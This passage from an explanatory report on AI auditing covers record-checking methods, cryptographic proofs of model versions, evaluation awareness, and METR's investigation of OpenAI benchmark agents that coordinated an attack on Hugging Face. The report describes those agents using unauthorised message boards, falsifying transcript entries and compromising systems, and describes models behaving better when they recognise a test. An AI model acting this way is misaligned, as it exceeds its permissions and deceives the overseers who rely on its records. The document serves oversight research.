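The government can also exert pressure by other means. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the company suspended access for all customers because separating them by nationality would have been difficult. The dispute concerned a possible way around the models' safeguards.

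This order reached further into a developer's internal use than a market withdrawal would, because it applied to employees. But export controls govern who may use a model and don't themselves let the government examine it. They could still give a developer a strong reason to accept an inspection that the law doesn't require. Lawfare reports that the models became available again on July 1, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose details of the voluntary scheme.

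The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, can compel companies to produce evidence. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. These demands resemble the EU's Article 91 requests more than an Article 92 evaluation. The FTC may obtain internal test results this way, but it did not choose those tests.

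The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies could therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors will apply. A company that misses the December deadline would break a public promise, but missing it would not by itself be illegal.

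The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of advanced models to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the bill enforces this by banning developers from deploying a model without complying, and defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that used a model only in-house could ignore the requirement without triggering the ban, and the department might not know the model existed.

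## Checking evidence that the audited company controls

A regulator that can order access still depends on the developer to connect it to the right model. Anyone who checks a company's records, or measurements it was ordered to make, depends on the company in the same way. For example, Guidehouse could recalculate Meta's totals, but Meta had counted the impressions. An audited company may, deliberately or by accident, leave cases out of a file, submit a version of the system other than the one it uses, or change the system during a study. An auditor who sees only what the company supplies will often not notice.

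### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the standard US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and would sell well, so they wrote software that recognised the published pattern and sharply reduced the emissions controls at all other times. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

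Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. Two of the cars also took the standard test at a state laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the road, relative to the limit | NOx in the laboratory, relative to the limit |
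|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | About 0.5 times |
| B | 5 to 20 times | About 0.4 times |
| C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not reported |

The university's news service later confirmed that the two highest emitters were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

The gap for cars A and B was hard to explain innocently, especially because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones. But these results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Car C also exceeded the limit on hills, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

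Regulators then questioned Volkswagen and tested the cars themselves. For more than 18 months, employees gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. In 2014 the company updated the software to make it better at recognising when a car was being tested, and told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. The road tests had revealed a discrepancy that Volkswagen had to explain, but establishing its cause took much longer.

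### Facebook's missing users

Facebook gave academics a huge data set showing how often its users viewed, clicked and shared individual web links. In September 2021, after researchers had been using it for about two years, the company admitted that the US figures were incomplete. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the figures covered only about half of US users, those politically engaged enough for the company to detect their leanings.

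Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, discovered that Facebook had given researchers incomplete data when he compared it with the company's public report on widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook apologised, but researchers told The Independent that they had lost months of work.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) could measure how users missing from Facebook's data affected their results because they also had an independent sample from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, they compared the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018. The share was 10% in the original Facebook data and 7% in the Nielsen sample, restricted to the same links. After Facebook added the missing users, the share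 in its data also fell to 7%.

The team published the mismatch in July 2021, weeks before Facebook announced the error. At the time, the mismatch could have had an ordinary cause, such as a difference between mobile and desktop users. An independent sample can therefore show that something is wrong without identifying the problem.

The error made Facebook look worse on this measure, which is some evidence that it was an honest mistake. Facebook had disclosed a limitation that distorted the figure more than the error did. The data set included only links with at least 100 public shares, and fake news was more likely to reach that threshold. Across all links in the Nielsen sample, fake news accounted for just 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Researchers could correct for the threshold because they knew about it.

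### Feed changes during the 2020 election study

In a 2023 *Science* study, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithmic one. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

Meta funded the study and supplied 12 co-authors. But under its agreement with the academics, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

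Under those terms, Meta could still change the feed, and during the experiment it introduced 63 temporary measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the *Science* paper had not reported that these measures affected its comparison group. Using Facebook's data on links, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

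As a rough calculation, suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from November 3 onwards, which was 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 40.9% less. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the fall. Still, the measures probably account for only part of the study's result.

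The researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not extend the result to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and noted that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. That defence is fair, but a reader who didn't know about the 63 measures had little reason to think the warning mattered so much.

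Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study. However, Meta did not have to record changes to its feed, even though the academics had to register their plans in advance. The public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 measures.

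### Comparing and tracing records

A comparison is most useful when the second source is independent. Giglietto's two sources both came from Facebook. They disagreed, so at least one was wrong, but even if they had agreed, both could have left out the same people. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can also release poor data to appear cooperative while hiding disparities.

If the file has one row per case, an auditor can check it more directly by finding cases elsewhere and looking them up in the file. For a hiring system, these cases could come from rejection emails collected from applicants, or from the auditor's own test applications. Mosnar and colleagues did this when they compared TikTok's records with the known activity of their own accounts.

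Suppose the company left out a share q of all cases, and the auditor looks up n cases chosen at random. The chance that every one of them is in the file is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of cases are missing, 59 lookups give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If 1% are missing, the auditor needs 299 lookups for the same chance. If half are missing, five lookups give a 97% chance. Researchers could not have used this method on Facebook's data, because it contained totals for each link and no rows for individual users.

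An auditor who traces rows in the company's file back to the original letters can find invented or altered entries, but not omissions. Finding omissions requires starting with cases from outside the file, and those cases should be typical. If a company keeps better records of people who complain, a sample of complaints will make its file look more complete than it is.

### Unannounced tests

Testing on random dates stops a company from preparing for an inspection it knows is coming, and repeated measurements can reveal a change in the system. Bagchi and colleagues found the shift on Facebook by looking at weekly averages over about a year, because a single average for the whole experiment would have hidden it.

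Volkswagen's software would have recognised the usual laboratory test on any date, so an unannounced visit using that test would not have caught the company. The content of a test therefore needs to be as unpredictable as its timing. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added screening for such software to its compliance checks (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). A settlement also required Volkswagen to test cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

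### Fixing the model version

Companies update AI models often, so a test result may describe a model that is no longer in use. A dishonest company could also have one model tested and deploy another. A cryptographic commitment guards against both problems. The company feeds the model's weights and a secret random number into a mathematical function and publishes the short output, which acts as a fingerprint. A good commitment is binding, meaning the company cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to, and hiding, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights.

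If the company gives an auditor the weights and the random number, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint and run the tests. If the company wants to keep the weights secret, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the company publishes commitments to its weights and training data. An outsider then chooses a question about them, such as whether a recommender is censoring posts, and the company proves the answer with a zero-knowledge proof.

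### How the proof works

1. The company commits to the model, and the two sides agree on the exact calculation. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and its results can vary slightly between computers, so the company converts the model to whole-number arithmetic.
2. The company runs the model on the test inputs and commits to the values it computed along the way.
3. The auditor sends random challenges, and the company's replies have to fit both the claimed result and each other.
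4. The company proves that its last replies match the commitments, and the auditor accepts or rejects the result.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table is a sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the auditor check a very long sum without adding it up.

Suppose the company has committed to four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that they add up to 10. It uses a formula that produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1:

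f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y

So f(0, 0) is 3, f(0, 1) is 1, f(1, 0) is 4 and f(1, 1) is 2. In the first round, the company adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) is 10, then picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) is 14, the company now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 14.

In the second round, the company sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) is 14 and picks a random y, say 7, which gives h(7) = −6. Finally, the company uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 7) is −6.

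If the company had falsely claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different line in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and real systems choose x and y from a vast range of values, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the auditor's random x. The company would then have to defend another false sum in each later round until the check against the commitment exposed it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

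This simple version reveals a little about the secret numbers, such as the value of f(5, 7). A zero-knowledge version hides these values with random masks without affecting the checks. For steps that are not sums, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

### What proofs cost

Checking a proof takes fairly little computing time, but producing one takes a lot. The table's figures for zkLLM come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and those for the other two systems come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but they used different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

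| System | Model size | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the ordinary computation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Proving the results of 10,000 test prompts of that length would cost about $640 and take one processor 11 days. That is affordable for an audit, but attaching a proof to every answer would be very expensive.

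Sable is unsuitable for secret models because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve avoids this, but by default each proof checks only one output token. Checking a whole reply requires an optional mode with a looser standard.

Converting a model to whole numbers also changes it. Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. Unless the company also serves the converted version to users, the proof applies to a model that is similar, but not identical, to the one they use.

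Some checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the company commits to all the values inside the network, then reveals a few along random paths from output to input. This takes milliseconds and can catch a company that substitutes a substantially different model, but it reveals some information about the weights. In the experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), access to a model's internals was likewise decisive for detecting substituted answers.

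Another option is a secure processor that signs a record of the software and weights it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes comparing that record with a public list of approved versions. This is much faster than a proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Test data that the company has already seen

A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular result on particular data does not show that the data resemble what the model will meet in use. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knew the test data in advance could certify a model as over 99% accurate when it was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly throughout. Six of the nine published certification schemes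 they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

The remedy is mostly to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data that played no part in building it. Reusing the data in a later audit would bring the problem back. *OVIG* (2026) applies the same principle to AI training by choosing which parts of a training run to check only after the company has committed to its records.

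Even fresh data can be unrepresentative. If an auditor tests a medical chatbot on exam questions, a valid proof of its score is little evidence of how it handles worried patients. No proof about the model can justify the choice of data, so the auditor has to justify it separately.

### Models that recognise a test

A commitment would not have exposed Volkswagen either, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Language models pose a similar problem, even if nobody programs it in. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better during a safety test than in ordinary use.

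In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes two ways to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers. Another language model scans the transcripts for such remarks, and people review the ones it flags. For the prompted measure, researchers ask the model to distinguish tests from real use. The institute notes that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes situations where a model would probably not yet be used.

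Companies' system cards usually report the unprompted measure. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 found spoken awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. This figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An auditor can apply the method for bounding missing outcomes to the 9% of transcripts that mentioned a test. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of the other transcripts, and the auditor treats the 9% as uninformative. If the test scenarios are otherwise realistic, the model's true rate of misbehaviour in them is between about 0.9% and 9.9%. Even this wide range assumes that the model never suspected a test without saying so.

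The prompted measure also has problems. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model used to generate the examples of real use could change which models ranked as most aware. A question that worked well on one model could also produce near-random answers from another.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably depends on the model and the task. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model behaved well only for the test.

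*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

With white-box access, researchers can check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. They can also adjust that activity to make the model behave more as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this adjustment worked on a model that researchers had trained to act differently during tests. However, detectors of test awareness can mislead because they may respond to a prompt's format instead of the model's suspicion.

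Reading transcripts of the model's ordinary work is the closest equivalent to a road test. The company holds those transcripts, so an auditor has to check that the set is complete, as with any other records. If the company published a cryptographic commitment to each day's log, it could not secretly alter or delete entries after learning which ones the auditor wanted, but the commitment would not reveal work that the company had never logged.

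## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to work out what the agents had done before the European Commission sent its questions about the incident. The outsiders could read the agents' transcripts but could not query the model behind most of the attack.

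### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

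The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the incident: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates covered, June 26 to July 13. This left out events that OpenAI had described publicly. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

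About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could request data and question staff, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

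OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' written reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

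### The transcripts and the message board

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The entries, most of them fragments of files, made up just over 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. From these, the investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

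On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour but a poor way to measure how common it was, because it left out agents that used the board without attacking anything. After the investigators pointed out this kind of gap in their drafts, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by searching for contact with the board. The investigators already had some of these.

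The investigators needed context as well as data. At first they thought a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

### Tracing 100 messages

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 text messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for where an agent posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their data set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13.

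This kind of lookup can reveal gaps in a company's file. If agents outside the data set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 4% chance of including at most one of theirs. So if the investigators could link at least 99 of the 100 sampled messages to agents in the data set, those agents very probably wrote more than 95% of all the messages. If the investigators had been unable to link five, they would have had no good reason to conclude that.

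Many transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent did, so METR estimates that the transcripts record a little over 90% of board activity.

The method also counts messages rather than agents, so it can miss agents that posted rarely. If 200 agents outside the data set had posted five messages each, they would have written about 1.6% of the roughly 63,000 text messages, and there would be about a one in five chance that none of their messages appeared in the sample. The sample would also miss agents that only read the board and messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, although METR believes those messages were a small minority.

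OpenAI supplied both sources, and the AI agents might have altered them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones because successful tampering might leave no trace. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had enough control of the system hosting it to make edits feasible. The investigators saw no successful edits or deletions in their transcripts, but they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

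### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the agent being summarized had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

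GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another developer would not have had this conflict of interest, but using one might have required sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers might have given a better second opinion, even if it was less capable.

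The errors matter more for some findings than for others. The number of messages on the board is easy to recount, but judgements about why agents acted as they did are much less reliable, because the investigators often could not read enough of a transcript to check a summary. Small random samples are a useful compromise. The investigators found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with one coordinating agent. The 95% interval for that share is wide, at about 15% to 49%, but it is enough to conclude that the coordinator's influence was not confined to a few agents.

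### What needed the model itself

Transcripts record only what the agents did in the situations that arose, so evaluators can't use them to establish what the same model would have done in a different situation.

| Question | How far the records could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Almost completely, though a few agents may have run other models |
| What were the agents told to do? | Well, because the transcripts include their original instructions |
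| Did they work together? | Well, because investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them |
| Did they try to hide their actions? | Well for attempts that left traces, but not for any that erased them |
| Why did they join the attack? | Partly, from written reasoning that may be incomplete |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Partly; a direct test would run the model again on different tasks |
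| Would the model do something worse in other circumstances? | Hardly at all; this needs new tests of the model |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | Hardly at all; this needs training data and earlier versions of the model |

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks, so it is plausible that the impossible tasks contributed. Measuring the effect would require query access, because an evaluator would need to run the same model on solvable tasks only and compare how often it cheated. But OpenAI had locked the model away because of what it did, so reactivating it for the investigators would have posed a real safety risk.

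The agreed scope did not cover the last two questions in the table, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents. Outsiders could have studied that pattern without access to the model if OpenAI had given them records from other periods.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Earlier in 2026, METR had tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers each company's internal use of AI, regardless of which models the company planned to release. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

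Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored the models. METR could therefore run its own tests, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the main model. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

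METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could include in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. This creates a selection effect, because a company that expected a bad result had more reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. The option could also affect the companies that stayed, since METR knew that any of them might withdraw if negotiations went badly. Allowing this may still have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt, because some of the four might otherwise have refused to join.

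### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started doing this with a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

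A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

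METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had weaker terms than these. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), their evidence included internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, but they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

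METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

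Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't judge it themselves. This is a serious limitation because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full version on November 27. Anthropic refused on December 4, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a second letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research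 and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne argued that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne's proposal seems reasonable and resembles how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions gave the IMA confidential access to information about its fraud model.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

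### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce, one of the four, would probably agree, since its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

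Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. It can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a useful protection because readers can see which questions the evaluators wanted to pursue but could not.

The agreement also has an unusual restriction that bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders will learn nothing from this project about internal-only models, which they have no other way to study. The Hugging Face investigators had less access to the main model they studied, which was also unreleased, but they could publish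 a detailed account of how it behaved.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

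This rule prevents an offhand or mistaken remark from becoming a published fact, but it could also exclude useful evidence. During the Hugging Face investigation, several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR published the remark and attributed it to the researchers. Under this rule, Apollo would have needed either its own evidence or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it.

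The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

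| Arrangement | Access | Scope | What the company can redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, early 2026 | Best internal models; answers to questions | Rogue deployments inside four companies | Its own non-public information | No company approval needed; silent exit possible |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | How far AI speeds up research | Any non-public information | METR can describe the effect of redactions |
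| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Internal tools, offices and staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories set in advance | No veto; METR can criticise redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on using staff conversations |
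| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models; selected tests and transcripts | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing on internal-only models |
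| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training | Confidential information | Some findings, as work progresses |

The labels don't reliably show what an evaluator can do. Most of these projects count as embedded evaluation, but only the October terms at Anthropic come close to giving outsiders the same access as employees.

### The case for working inside

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Second, the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Third, test results can be misleading if the model recognizes that it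 is being tested.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first two points. OpenAI said that it never intended to release the main model, so a test before release would not have covered it. An evaluator reading training transcripts in May might have noticed the unauthorised message boards two months before the attack, though this is far from certain given how much there was to read. An evaluator who arrived at the end of July would have been too late to prevent the attack.

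*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, adds that a company can give evaluators more sensitive material if they work on its premises under its security controls. Evaluators can also change direction when they find something unexpected, as the investigators at OpenAI did when they asked for a better set of transcripts.

GovAI recommends that companies start now with at least three subjects: how they monitor internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. It wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's agreements fall short of this because they last for limited periods and focus more on alignment and monitoring than on agents' permissions.

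### Dependence on the company's goodwill

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of banking regulators, who station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot tell them to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

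Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. That may be enough to answer a single question about the pace of research, but not to follow everything a large AI company trains and uses. The new team of six is bigger but has a much wider brief.

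The criticism that outside evaluators lack authority is also fair, but their work still has some value. METR could not force Anthropic to disclose anything, but it told the public that most of the key evidence was missing. A company that ended the arrangement after a bad report would also attract attention, at least if the terms didn't let it end the arrangement without public notice. Evaluators therefore have some influence, but much less than a regulator with a legal right of access.

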